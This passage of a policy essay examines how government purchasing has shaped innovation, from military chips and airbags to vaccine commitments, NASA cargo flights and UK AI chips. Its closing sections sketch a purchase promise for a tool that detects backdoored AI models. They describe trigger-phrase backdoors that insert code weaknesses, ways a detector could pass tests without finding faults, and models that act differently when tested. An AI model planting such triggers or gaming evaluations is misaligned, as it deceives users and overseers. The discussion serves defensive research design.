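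The programme also gave manufacturers less practice with each design than the orders of the 1960s had. Its six contractors' total output passed 100,000 chips in the mid-1980s, but this was spread over many designs. FedTech (2018) reports that Fairchild alone shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo in 1964.

### What the programme changed in commercial chips

Most of the praise for VHSIC's influence comes from people who ran it or worked for its contractors. Leonard Weisberg, who designed the programme and later became an executive at the contractor Honeywell, estimated that it made advanced military chips available three to five years early. Larry Sumney, its first director, wrote that it had also led commercial manufacturers to speed up their work. He recalled that many people in the 1970s believed half-micron chips would not arrive before the end of the century.

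The VHSIC Program Office said the program's goals were within leading semiconductor companies' existing development plans. Intel refused to take part, yet by late 1988 it was preparing to release the 80486, a processor with more than a million transistors and 1-micron features. Commercial demand was therefore driving the same improvements in chips, and at least one major firm kept pace without the Pentagon's money. GAO similarly noted that nobody knew what the market would have done without the manufacturing subsidies.

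Estimates of how much private money the programme attracted also vary widely. Weisberg thought the contractors had invested at least twice what they received, and put Honeywell's investment alone at about $300 million. Slomovic gives $300 million for all the contractors together. GAO found that more than a dozen other firms were paying for their own VHSIC manufacturing capability to keep up with the contractors. That spending would be a spillover from the programme if the firms would not have done it otherwise, but some were probably preparing for the next generation of chips anyway.

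Few commercial products used VHSIC technology directly. The final report's section on commercial applications describes a single family of desktop supercomputers. Their manufacturer used VHSIC technology for the chips that connected the processors, but ordinary commercial chips for the arithmetic.

The programme's clearest commercial success was VHDL, the VHSIC Hardware Description Language, which lets engineers describe a chip's structure and behaviour in a standard form and simulate the chip before anyone makes it. The Program Office had first planned a complete set of design software, but decided that it could not afford one and that commercial firms would probably develop the tools themselves. It paid for a common language instead, starting in 1983. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, adopted VHDL as a technical standard later in the decade. The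 Pentagon then made VHDL documentation a condition of purchase for custom digital chips that suppliers designed after September 1988.

By 1990 all the major American design-software companies and more than 50 universities were using VHDL. GAO's 1984 budget figures show $62.2 million for all of the programme's design software, or 8 percent of the expected total, and VHDL cost only part of that.

### Whether market share explains the difference

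The government changed the chip industry more when it was the main customer than when it was a minor one, as the spending-limit argument implies. But the industry was also much younger in 1962. Firms had made few integrated circuits, so each large order added a lot to their experience, and they had no established commercial product to protect. By 1980 they had been producing chips in high volume for years, so they had less to learn from a military programme.

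Military and commercial needs had also become less alike. In the 1960s, computer makers could benefit from the small, reliable circuits that missiles needed, but in the 1980s a calculator company had no use for protection against radiation. Meeting the military's requirements now earned firms little extra profit from other customers (E in the earlier model), so they had a reason to make separate military chips and leave their main products unchanged.

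Secrecy reduced the commercial benefit further. When Congress authorised the programme's first funding, it asked for export controls on the technology under the rules for weapons. Some Pentagon officials later wanted to classify the whole programme. That did not happen, but a 1986 instruction put unclassified VHSIC information under controls similar to those for classified material. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, another large chipmaker, cited the risk of such restrictions as a reason for staying out. Contractors had joined partly to develop products for commercial customers, and they worried that Japanese competitors would get ahead while the rules confined American technology to weapons.

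VHDL can be compared with the chips from the same programme, since the buyer and its market share were the same for both. The Pentagon lifted the weapons export rules on information about the language in January 1984, and VHDL spread widely, while the chips found few commercial uses. Freedom from export controls probably helped, but VHDL also met a need that every chip designer had, and a language is much easier to copy than a factory process.

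Market share therefore explains only part of the difference. In the late 1950s the government bought about 40 percent of American semiconductors, yet its research programmes backed the wrong designs for miniature circuits. In the 1980s the military made up only 7 percent of the market, but it established a language that commercial firms adopted.

A government's share of sales seems to matter most when it wants something that other customers do not. Chipmakers catered to military requirements while the military was a major customer. When it no longer was, the Pentagon had to pay for the work directly. After VHSIC ended, the Advisory Group on Electron Devices, a federal committee that advised the Pentagon, reported that no defence investments were steering commercial silicon technology towards military needs. If governments provide 3 percent or less of an AI developer's revenue, they probably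 cannot count on their orders alone to produce safety research that only they value. They may have more success with a test or standard that the developer's other customers also want.

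## Airbags, accessible software and green buildings in government orders

For the 1985 model year, the US government bought 5,300 Ford cars with airbags, when no American manufacturer sold cars with them to the public. For the 1990 model year, the industry planned to build 3.3 million cars with driver-side airbags. A federal safety rule that took effect in the same years probably explains more of this growth than the government's order does. But the order covered only about one in every 2,000 cars that Americans bought in 1985, so if it caused even a modest part of the growth, its effect was very large for its size.

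### The airbag order

General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped. In October 1981 Raymond Peck, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cancelled a rule that would have made carmakers protect people who did not fasten their seat belts. Carmakers could have complied with airbags or automatic belts, which close around the occupant. Nearly all planned to use the automatic belts, which were cheaper.

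Peck still wanted airbags on the road. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) traces the government order to calls Peck made to carmakers around the time of his decision. General Motors and Chrysler were not interested. Ford was still paying for a pilot airbag plant it had stopped using, and its head of safety engineering worked out a plan with Peck for GSA to request bids for 5,000 compact cars. The agencies announced the plan in April 1983 without mentioning that they already had a supplier in mind.

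Ford agreed a year later to supply the cars at $7,000 each, or $35 million in all. According to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), the airbags accounted for about $1,050 of each car's cost, and NHTSA paid that part. The airbags therefore cost the government about $5.25 million. Albaum says NHTSA paid the full $7,000, but Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, like GAO, said that NHTSA paid only for the airbags. The Defense Department bought another 300 cars.

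At the delivery ceremony, Dole presented the government's purchase as a way to encourage manufacturers to sell airbags to anyone who wanted them, and to encourage private companies to order them for their own fleets (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985).

Meanwhile, the Supreme Court had ruled that Peck's cancellation was unlawful, and in July 1984 Dole issued a new rule. It required automatic protection in 10 percent of each manufacturer's cars from September 1986, rising in steps to all cars from September 1989. Only 12.5 percent of occupants wore seat belts, by the Department of Transportation's figures. To encourage airbags, the rule counted a car as one and a half cars if it had automatic protection other than a belt for the driver and automatic protection of any kind for the front passenger. The requirement would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt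 laws by April 1989.

| Date | The order and Ford's airbag option | The federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | | NHTSA cancels the earlier rule |
| April 1983 | Agencies announce the plan to buy 5,000 cars | |
| June 1983 | | Supreme Court overturns the cancellation |
| April 1984 | Ford agrees to supply the cars | |
| July 1984 | | Dole issues the new rule |
| By September 1984 | Ford announces an airbag option for 1986 models | |
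| August 1985 | | NHTSA lets a driver airbag and an ordinary passenger belt count as one car |
| March 1986 | GSA and Ford fail to agree a price for more cars | |
| March 1987 | | Department extends that credit to September 1993 |

### How much the order changed

According to an article in The American Prospect, the order prompted Ford to offer airbags to the public. One co-author claims to have persuaded GSA to issue the specification, so he had an interest in the order's success. The dates are consistent with the article's account, because Ford committed to the government cars before Dole issued her rule. But Ford announced the option for ordinary buyers only after the rule came out, and by then it knew it would probably need some form of automatic protection within a few years.

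The option sold badly. Ford charged $830 for it, a price its own safety director called unattractive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had expected Ford to sell about 17,500 cars with airbags in 1986. By May 1987 Ford had sold 1,453, according to Albaum, and it cut the price from $815 to $295.

Further government orders were small. GSA bought about 50,000 vehicles a year, but none of its 1986 cars had airbags because it could not agree on a price with Ford, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). GSA later paid $12 million for another 1,500 cars, or $8,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*. If nothing else had happened, Ford might well have stopped offering airbags, as General Motors had.

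Ford could fit airbags to the government's cars without changing the rest of its production. This is the case in the earlier model of the supplier's choice where a separate version is cheap to make, so the purchase does little for other customers.

The rule gave Ford a reason to make far more. In June 1986, Ford asked NHTSA to keep counting cars with only a driver airbag toward compliance, because it had not solved the problems of passenger airbags. In return, Ford said it would probably put driver airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year. An executive later told the Senate that this meant closer to a million cars a year than half a million. Large orders also lowered the cost. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that TRW, a major airbag producer, put the price at $300 for orders of more than a million. IIHS expected the industry to build about 480,000 cars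 with driver airbags for 1989 and almost seven times as many, 3.3 million, for 1990, the first model year in which every car had to comply.

But the rule did not require airbags. Ford's first choice for complying was a motorised belt that added $150 to the cost of a car. Albaum thinks airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government help, and gives Peck's contracts some of the credit for keeping suppliers in business. Albaum, who was on the IIHS board when it backed Ford's request, admits he isn't neutral. Mercedes-Benz was also a much larger customer for the suppliers, and IIHS expected it to sell 85,000 cars with airbags in America in 1986. Peck had lobbied Mercedes too, but had not ordered any cars from it.

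The government cars also provided evidence that airbags worked. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) covers them and 539 police cars that NHTSA had paid to have fitted with airbags. The airbags inflated in 167 crashes, and none of the drivers in those crashes suffered severe or critical injuries. Two airbags went off in parked cars without a collision. One driver died when his car hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles an hour and the crash destroyed the electrical system before the airbag could inflate. GAO had warned that the fleet was too small to show statistically whether airbags reduced deaths and injuries, but it expected useful evidence on their reliability.

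Mannering and Winston (1995) attribute the spread of airbags to consumer demand, which grew as people heard about real crashes from the media and friends. The government fleet may have contributed to this, but the most famous crash, a head-on collision between two Chryslers whose drivers both walked away, happened in 1990. By then Chrysler had already decided to make airbags standard.

The order most likely gave Ford a working product a year or two sooner, just as a rule was about to reward having one. Five million dollars was a low price for that. But the later growth to millions of cars also depended on the rule and on consumers.

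An earlier GSA purchase was less successful. Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, reports that only American Motors bid to supply 3,177 sedans, for about $4.5 million, or roughly $1,400 each. The larger carmakers did not need the order.

### Accessible software

A carmaker can put airbags in only some of its cars, but accessible software is harder to sell as a separate version. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. For example, a blind employee must be able to operate a program with a screen reader, which reads the display aloud. Congress strengthened the requirement in 1998, and detailed standards took effect in 2001.

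In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) argues that Section 508 changed the commercial market without regulating it. Suppliers had to document how far their products met the standards. Other public bodies and large companies then asked for the same documents, and suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

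It makes sense for a software company to sell the same accessible version to all its customers. Screen readers depend on labels and keyboard controls throughout a program, so a company with two versions would have to write and test many changes twice. Selling another copy of the accessible version costs almost nothing, and customers who do not need the accessibility features lose little by having them.

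Tillipman gives no figures on how many suppliers acted this way, and companies had other reasons to make software accessible. The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, published accessibility guidelines in 1999, before the federal standards took effect, and companies faced lawsuits under disability law. Section 508 probably reinforced these pressures, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from theirs.

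Compliance has been poor. In a 2023 assessment, GSA found that less than 30 percent of the most viewed web pages, documents and videos on federal systems fully met the standards. Agencies make much of this material themselves, so the figure reflects their own practices more than their suppliers'. But if agencies do not check their own web pages, they probably do not check software thoroughly before they buy it.

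Suppliers usually fill in the conformance documents themselves, and if no product fully complies, an agency may buy the one that comes closest. A company can therefore keep its contract with a flawed product as long as its competitors' products are no better. In 2025, WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, ran an automated test on a million popular home pages and found errors on 94.8 percent of them. Most of those sites' owners do not sell software to the government, but the result suggests that federal purchasing has not made accessibility the norm across the web.

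### Energy-saving computers

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the Energy Star label in 1992 for computers and monitors that used little power when idle. A desktop computer had to drop to 30 watts or less. In April 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy only computers, monitors and printers that met the standard, unless they could justify an exception, for example because of a large difference in cost.

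The federal government bought about 6 percent of American computers at the time, according to The American Prospect. That was similar to the military's share of the chip market in the 1980s, but the order called for something that other customers could use. Laptop makers already had ways of saving power to make batteries last. Adding similar features to a desktop cost little and cut the owner's electricity bill, so manufacturers had hardly any reason to keep making a less efficient version for everyone else.

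Most computers and monitors on the American market met the standard within a few years. However, some manufacturers had joined the programme before Clinton's order and might have converted their other models anyway, so the order may mainly have sped up the change.

Many of the computers saved less power than they could have. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, surveyed offices after working hours in 2003 and found that about 60 percent of desktop computers were fully on and about 4 percent were in a low-power mode. A manufacturer could meet the purchasing standard by including a power-saving feature, even if users or their technical staff then turned it off.

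The Energy Star label was also easy to get. In 2010 GAO investigators submitted 20 fictitious products for approval and obtained it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. EPA then began to require independent laboratory tests.

The American Prospect describes a similar but smaller programme called Buy Quiet. In 1979 and 1980, EPA encouraged states and towns to ask for quieter compressors and lawn equipment. Within two years, about thirty communities had requested bids for them, and the quieter products cost no more than noisy ones. The article doesn't report whether private customers ended up with quieter machines too.

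### Green buildings in Californian cities

The whole country was exposed to the federal purchases of cars, software and computers at once, so it is hard to tell what would have happened to these products without them. City purchasing rules are easier to study because cities that adopt them can be compared with cities that do not. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel made this comparison in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), a study of Californian cities that required their own new buildings to be green.

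The rules relied on LEED, a rating system run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. A building earns points for features such as saving energy and water, and it is certified if it earns enough of them. The rules did not apply to private developers in these cities.

A city that adopts such a rule probably has more environmentally minded residents, so its developers might have built more green buildings anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched the adopting cities with similar cities that had no rule. They also followed cities over time and used instrumental variables, a statistical method that can help separate cause from effect when two things influence each other.

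Private developers adopted LEED more in cities with a purchasing rule than in the matched cities, and more local building professionals gained LEED qualifications. The researchers think the rules helped solve a coordination problem. Developers hesitate to order a green building when few architects and contractors know how to build one, and professionals have little reason to train when few developers want green buildings. A city that needs several green buildings gives professionals a reason to train, and private developers can then hire them.

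The study also found more private LEED building in cities that bordered the adopters. These neighbours had no purchasing rule of their own, so developers there were not trying to please a city government that had just adopted one. Architects and contractors work across city boundaries, so if the rules worked by training them, we would expect an effect in neighbouring cities.

Matching can account only for differences that the researchers measured. A city might have adopted its rule because local architects were already becoming interested in green building, and neighbouring cities could have shared that interest. The study also measured use of the standard rather than energy saved, and a developer can earn some LEED points without saving energy. The study is good evidence that a small public buyer can influence private customers, but it does not show that the buyer can cause new research,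 because the cities were helping to spread a standard that already existed.

### What the buyers could specify and test

In each of these cases, the government asked for something firms already knew how to make. The results were best when it was also cheap and useful to other customers, as with energy-saving computers.

The buyers could also, in principle, check what they received. GAO reports that Ford had to test its airbags before delivery and that NHTSA would judge the results against federal safety standards. Anyone with a meter can measure an idle computer's power use. Accessibility takes more judgement, but a buyer can ask a blind person to try the software with a screen reader. Energy Star certified fictitious products because it didn't examine them, a problem that independent testing could fix.

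The airbag order avoided the part of the technology that still needed research. The government's cars had no passenger airbags because Ford was worried about children sitting too close to them, a danger it still listed among its unsolved problems in 1986. When passenger airbags became common, they killed some children. Albaum reports that before the late 1990s they were estimated to have killed more children under thirteen than they saved. Manufacturers later made airbags that inflated less forcefully, and safety groups urged parents to put children in the back seat.

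Some AI safety measures, such as safeguards against generating child abuse images, resemble the driver's airbag because they already exist, and a government could require them and test whether they work. Other problems, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, are more like the passenger airbag in 1986 because suppliers have no agreed solution to install. Even a model that passes a test may behave badly in use.

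Many agencies could not run such tests themselves. Tillipman notes that their purchasing staff generally lack the expertise, equipment and classified information to assess how well an advanced model can carry out cyberattacks. They would have to rely on a central body, as they already do for cloud security. A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified process to decide which models are powerful enough for special handling. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model just to pass, but also harder for them to know what to improve and for other customers to judge what a result means. The accessibility standards and the 30-watt limit were public, so any firm could design a product to meet them and any customer could ask for the same.

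## Advance promises to buy vaccines and space cargo flights

Ford already had a working airbag when the government ordered one, but under an advance market commitment, companies have to finish the research at their own expense before they are paid. The best-known of these commitments helped pay for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which have probably saved hundreds of thousands of lives. However, companies had nearly finished two of the three vaccines before the donors promised anything, so the scheme is weaker evidence that such promises lead to research than its reputation suggests. NASA's cargo programme, which paid companies in stages to develop rockets and spacecraft, is better evidence, though one of its three companies failed.

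### How the vaccine commitment worked

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Rich countries already had a vaccine, but it covered the strains common there, and poor countries could not offer manufacturers much money for a different one.

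Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to change this. Italy promised $635 million and Britain $485 million, and the World Bank held the money. Gavi, an international organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Gavi's *How it works* sets out the procedure:

1. The scheme had a specification, called the target product profile. Among other things, a vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60 percent of serious cases in the region.
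2. Gavi forecast how many doses countries would want, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, invited manufacturers to offer a yearly supply.
3. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the specification.
4. A manufacturer whose vaccine passed signed a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each.
5. In return, it got a share of the $1.5 billion. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised X million received X/200 of the fund, paid as an extra $3.50 a dose until its share ran out.

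GSK and Pfizer won the first contracts in 2010 and each promised 30 million doses a year, according to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), a review by three economists who had helped design the scheme. That promise entitled each company to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. Each would receive $7 per dose for its first 64 million doses, half from the fund, and at most $3.50 per dose after that. Over ten years, 300 million doses would bring each company up to $1.05 billion in ordinary payments and $225 million in subsidy.

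The $1.5 billion subsidy was only a small part of the scheme's cost. Buying 200 million doses a year for ten years at $3.50 each would cost another $7 billion, which Gavi and the recipient countries had to pay. A manufacturer was unlikely to build a factory for the subsidy alone.

### Whether the promise sped up research

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018 nearly half of the children in the 73 countries were getting a full course, a higher proportion than in the rest of the world. Coverage would have been higher if India, by far the largest of these countries, had started before 2017. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines immunised more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives.

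The 700,000 is an estimate of what the vaccines achieved, and some of those children would have received a vaccine without the promise. GSK and Pfizer would also very likely have finished their research without it. Their vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made the promise in 2007, and both companies had much richer customers. In 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $137 a dose, 47 times the $2.90 that Gavi was paying by then.

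A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, was further from completion when the scheme began and qualified only in 2019. Kremer and colleagues think the $262 million left in the fund may have helped attract the company. But the vaccine also received a lot of direct research funding, so it is hard to say how much the promise added.

There is better evidence that the scheme got vaccines to children sooner. Kremer and colleagues compare it with the introduction of vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought those vaccines over a similar period without an advance commitment. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did, and shortages were less severe. If it had caught up only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have been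 immunised and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. Assuming the same number of lives saved per immunised child, those 67 million infants account for about 310,000 of the 700,000 lives saved.

That comparison uses only one other vaccine, which the economists chose from six candidates by ruling out the other five. Rotavirus vaccines may have spread more slowly because of problems at their manufacturers or doubts in health ministries. *Unjournal evals*, a set of notes from a project that reviews working papers, calls the estimates "spreadsheet empirics" and notes that the paper did not go through full peer review. Kremer and colleagues say they have no valid way of knowing what would have happened without the promise.

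They argue that this hardly matters, because the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the scheme. That may be too generous. Spending $1.5 billion for 12 million years of healthy life works out to $125 a year, excluding the cost of the extra doses. If the promise caused only a tenth of the acceleration, the figure rises to $1,250. The WHO counts a treatment as highly cost-effective if a year of healthy life costs less than a country's annual output per person, and $1,250 is above that limit in the poorest of Gavi's countries. The scheme was probably still a good use of money, since a tenth is a low guess and the benefits continued after 2018. It has had much less visible success in steering research.

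### Designing for products near to and far from completion

These promises address what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a company spends $300 million on research and a factory, after which each dose costs $1 to make. Once the $300 million is spent, the company is better off selling at $1.50 a dose than not selling at all, so a large buyer can push the price down to that level. On 300 million doses, the company would earn back only $150 million. If it expects this, it will not invest. A buyer can prevent the problem by committing to a price before the company invests, provided the company believes the commitment.

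In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) formally model this bargaining and find that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is in development.

For a product near completion, most of the research is done and the difficulty is getting companies to build enough capacity. A simple subsidy per dose does not achieve this, because a company that builds a bigger factory gets the money sooner but gets no more of it. If a fund of $1.5 billion pays a single supplier $3.50 a dose, it runs out after 429 million doses. The supplier would collect it all in about two years by making 200 million doses a year, or in nearly nine years by making 50 million. Under the pneumococcal contracts, a company that promised 50 million doses a year could claim only a quarter of the fund, so it had a reason to promise more.

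The buyer of a nearly finished vaccine can read the published trials, so it has a fair idea whether the vaccine works, but it knows less about what the vaccine costs to make. Some activists complained that $3.50 was well above the manufacturing cost. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price at which a company would take part, which may be higher, for instance because a low price in poor countries could lead richer ones to ask for discounts. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 percent chance that the companies would refuse $2, because so many people would die if they refused. Both companies later accepted $2.90, so the scheme probably overpaid at least one of them.

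When a product is still far from being developed, the buyer knows little about which approaches could work, while researchers know more about their own chances. A promise to pay for results lets the buyer avoid choosing an approach in advance. The buyer also cannot foresee everything the product should do, so a vaccine could meet the written specification and still be unwanted. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend asking the countries that use the vaccine to pay part of the price. If they refuse, the donors keep their money.

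The number of winners matters too. Gavi held back part of its fund for later suppliers because it wanted competition and a secure supply. For a product that is far from ready, reserving money for the second and third companies reduces what the first can win, which weakens the incentive to start. A single reward gives the strongest incentive, but the buyer then has to rely on the price ceiling instead of competition to keep the price down.

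Kremer and colleagues think that products far from completion might bring larger benefits, but they expect politicians to prefer nearly finished ones. A company with an almost finished product has good reason to lobby for a promise to buy it and for a specification that fits it. A politician who backs a product far from completion may leave office before anyone delivers it.

Governments promised billions of dollars for Covid-19 vaccines, which were still far from ready at the start of 2020. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, on condition that regulators authorised the vaccine, which they did in December. Pfizer took no American money for development, although Germany gave BioNTech a grant. Moderna received almost a billion dollars for development as well as an advance order. The US spent more than $10 billion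 on vaccines that year. COVAX, an international scheme that Gavi helped to run, supplied 2 billion doses to 146 economies and helped to avert an estimated 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones, according to Gavi's *Protecting Our Future*. But Covid-19 is a poor guide to what a promise to buy can do on a small budget, because any company with a working vaccine could have expected most of the world to want it, and governments were also paying for research and factories.

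### NASA's payments for cargo flights

NASA's commercial cargo programme cost much less. In the mid-2000s the agency was planning to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to send supplies to the International Space Station. It offered to pay part of the cost for companies to develop their own rockets, rather than ordering one built to a NASA design.

NASA and each company agreed on milestones, such as a design review, an engine test and a demonstration flight, with a fixed payment for each. A company that missed a milestone wasn't paid for it, and the company covered any costs above what was expected. Some milestones required the company to raise a certain amount from private investors. NASA therefore took more risk than the vaccine donors, who paid only for finished doses, but less than a government that covers all of a contractor's costs.

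In 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler could have earned up to $207 million, but it failed to raise the private money it needed, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million. Most of the unspent money went to a replacement, Orbital Sciences. SpaceX delivered its first cargo to the station in 2012, more than two years behind its original schedule, and Orbital followed in 2013.

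NASA paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million for development. SpaceX added about $450 million of its own, and Orbital also put in more than NASA paid it. Together the companies spent at least $740 million, compared with NASA's $684 million.

The companies could also expect NASA to be a large customer once they had developed their rockets. In December 2008 NASA signed contracts worth $3.5 billion for 20 cargo flights, 12 by SpaceX and 8 by Orbital, before either company had flown the rocket it planned to use. These contracts were the part of the programme most like an advance market commitment, and were five times the size of the development payments. SpaceX was close to running out of money at the time. It had announced its Falcon 9 rocket in 2005, before NASA chose it, so the idea did not come from NASA, but without NASA the company might well not have survived to build it.

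SpaceX said it spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9, a figure NASA said it had verified. In 2011 NASA used its standard cost model to estimate that developing a similar rocket under its traditional contracts would have cost about $4 billion. The estimate fell to $1.7 billion when NASA set the model for a more commercial approach.

The difference between $4 billion and $1.7 billion is the model's estimate of what a commercial approach saves. The further drop to $300 million must come from something else, such as SpaceX's engineering, its making most parts itself, or errors in a model based on older rockets. SpaceX had already spent about $90 million on Falcon 1, a smaller rocket that used an early version of the same engine. Paying by milestones seems to have saved NASA a lot of money, but it probably didn't cut the cost by a factor of thirteen.

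Private customers also wanted Falcon 9 to launch commercial satellites, so SpaceX had a reason to invest more than NASA would pay back. In the earlier model of the supplier's choice, the profit from other customers (E) was large. Orbital built its Antares rocket under the same kind of agreement, but Antares has flown almost entirely for NASA. The payment method was the same for both companies, so it cannot explain why only SpaceX changed the launch market.

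### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

The British government is now trying an advance commitment for AI hardware. In the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sets aside £150 million to buy new chips for inference (running trained AI models). It had previously announced £100 million. The chips will go into a £750 million public supercomputer, and DSIT plans to spend a further £250 million on specialised hardware for the same machine.

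DSIT intended to award the £150 million in summer 2026 and to have the first chips running in early 2028, according to its *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice for organisations that might host the machine. The promise therefore has no results to judge yet. If DSIT picks its suppliers well before their chips are ready, the scheme will work more like an early order than an open offer to anyone who meets the specification. Companies that lose the first award could then compete only for the later £250 million.

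The promise is small next to private investment in the same technology. Fractile, a British company that designs inference chips, raised £165 million in May 2026. In November it raised a further £500 million or more, partly from two state investors, as the Cabinet Office (2026) announced in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The prospect of a government order may have reassured some investors, but AI companies' demand for faster and cheaper chips is enough to explain the investors' interest. According to Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding*, the plan does not require the chips to come from British companies, so some of the benefit may go abroad.

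DSIT wants fast, efficient chips, which AI companies want too. Hardware security has its own £18 million research programme in the plan. The purchase may show whether a government can write a good specification for a fast-moving technology, but it isn't meant to produce safety research.

### What a promise to buy an AI safety tool would need

Suppose a government wanted a tool that finds concealed faults in AI models. A model with such a fault behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. For example, it might write secure code unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a weakness that an attacker can use. Somebody with access to the model could have planted this behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably miss it because nobody would think to try the phrase. The figures in this example are invented.

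The government would first have to write a specification. It might give the tool full access to a model and a fixed amount of computing, and require it to find at least 90 percent of the faulty models while wrongly flagging at most 1 percent of the sound ones. This may not be strict enough. If one model in a thousand is faulty, a tool that just met the specification would catch 90 of the 100 faulty models among 100,000 and raise 999 false alarms. Eleven out of twelve alarms would be wrong, and users would soon ignore them.

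A better specification might require the tool to produce the trigger itself. Anyone could then enter the phrase, see whether the model misbehaves, and dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. This is a much harder task, though, and a tool that only gave a reliable warning might also be worth having.

An independent tester would then have to try the tool on a mix of faulty and sound models, without the supplier knowing which are which. To be 95 percent confident that the tool finds at least 90 percent of faults, the tester would need to see it catch all of 29 faulty models. To be equally confident that it flags no more than 1 percent of sound models, the tester would need to see it flag none of 299 sound ones. Nobody can afford to train 328 frontier models for this, so the tester would have to alter copies of a few existing models. A tool that passed might still fail on a model of a different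 design.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, could do the testing. It has a £10.5 million contract to set up a Centre for AI Measurement, whose work will include performance measures for highly capable systems, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). For this testing, the laboratory would need secure computing and people skilled at hiding faults, and the supplier should have no say in choosing either.

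Payment could follow the pneumococcal scheme in some respects. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the government would not need capacity commitments. But the hold-up problem would be worse than with vaccines, because once a tool exists a buyer could argue for a price near zero. Suppose the government promises $100 million. It pays $20 million when the tool passes the test and then $40,000 for each of the first 2,000 scans. The customer pays $10,000 per scan, which is also the highest price the supplier may ever charge. Gavi's *Amended AVMA Key Terms* (2025) describes a similar split in its newer scheme for vaccine makers in Africa, with one payment when the WHO approves a vaccine and another for each dose delivered. Like the countries' share of the vaccine price, the customer's $10,000 would help show whether the product is useful, since a tool is probably not much use to developers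 who will not pay that much for a scan.

If ten companies compete for the $100 million and there is an even chance that one of them succeeds, their combined expected reward is $50 million. They have no good reason to spend more than that in total, and they would spend less once they allowed for the cost of running the scans. The government could have bought $50 million of research directly through contracts. The promise lets companies choose their own approaches and spares the government from paying if they all fail, but on average it does not buy more research per dollar.

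A promise to buy a tool can support more research if other customers also want it. If banks and software companies would pay another $100 million for scans, the expected reward doubles to $100 million, and the competition can support twice as much research with no more public money. Demand from other customers explains most of the extra private investment in both the vaccine and the rocket cases. When only the government wants the product, its budget limits the promise, much as the spending-limit argument claims.

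### How a supplier could pass the test without solving the problem

The tester has to plant the faults, which may leave traces. If the tester made every faulty model by retraining a copy of a sound one, a tool could pass by detecting recent retraining, without finding the fault. The tester could guard against this by retraining the sound models too, on harmless material. But there may be other traces the tester doesn't know about, and a supplier might not know that its tool relies on one. Requiring the tool to find the trigger itself would prevent most passes of this kind.

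A supplier could also retake the test until it passed. A tool that finds only 85 percent of faults has less than a 1 percent chance of catching 29 out of 29. With twenty attempts on fresh sets of models, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 16 percent. The contract would have to limit the number of attempts or make later tests harder. Reusing the same models would be worse, because the supplier could learn about them from each failure.

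A tool might also find every kind of fault in the test and miss the ones that attackers invent afterwards. An attacker who can get hold of the tool can adjust a fault until the tool no longer finds it. Buyers of space cargo flights don't have this problem, because cargo either reaches the station or does not, and no rival is trying to stop it. American intelligence researchers have already tested detectors on planted faults, and a purchase promise could build on that work, but a tool that passes such a test may be of little use a year later.

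The government could hold back some of the money until the tool passes a second test with new faults, but this brings back the hold-up problem. Once a company had done the research, the tester could make the second test as hard as it liked, and a company that feared this would invest less at the start. The government might publish in advance the rules for making new faults, or let an outside panel set them, but the more precisely it describes the second test, the easier the test is to prepare for. Vaccine buyers faced less of this tension because publishing the specifications for a vaccine does not change how bacteria behave.

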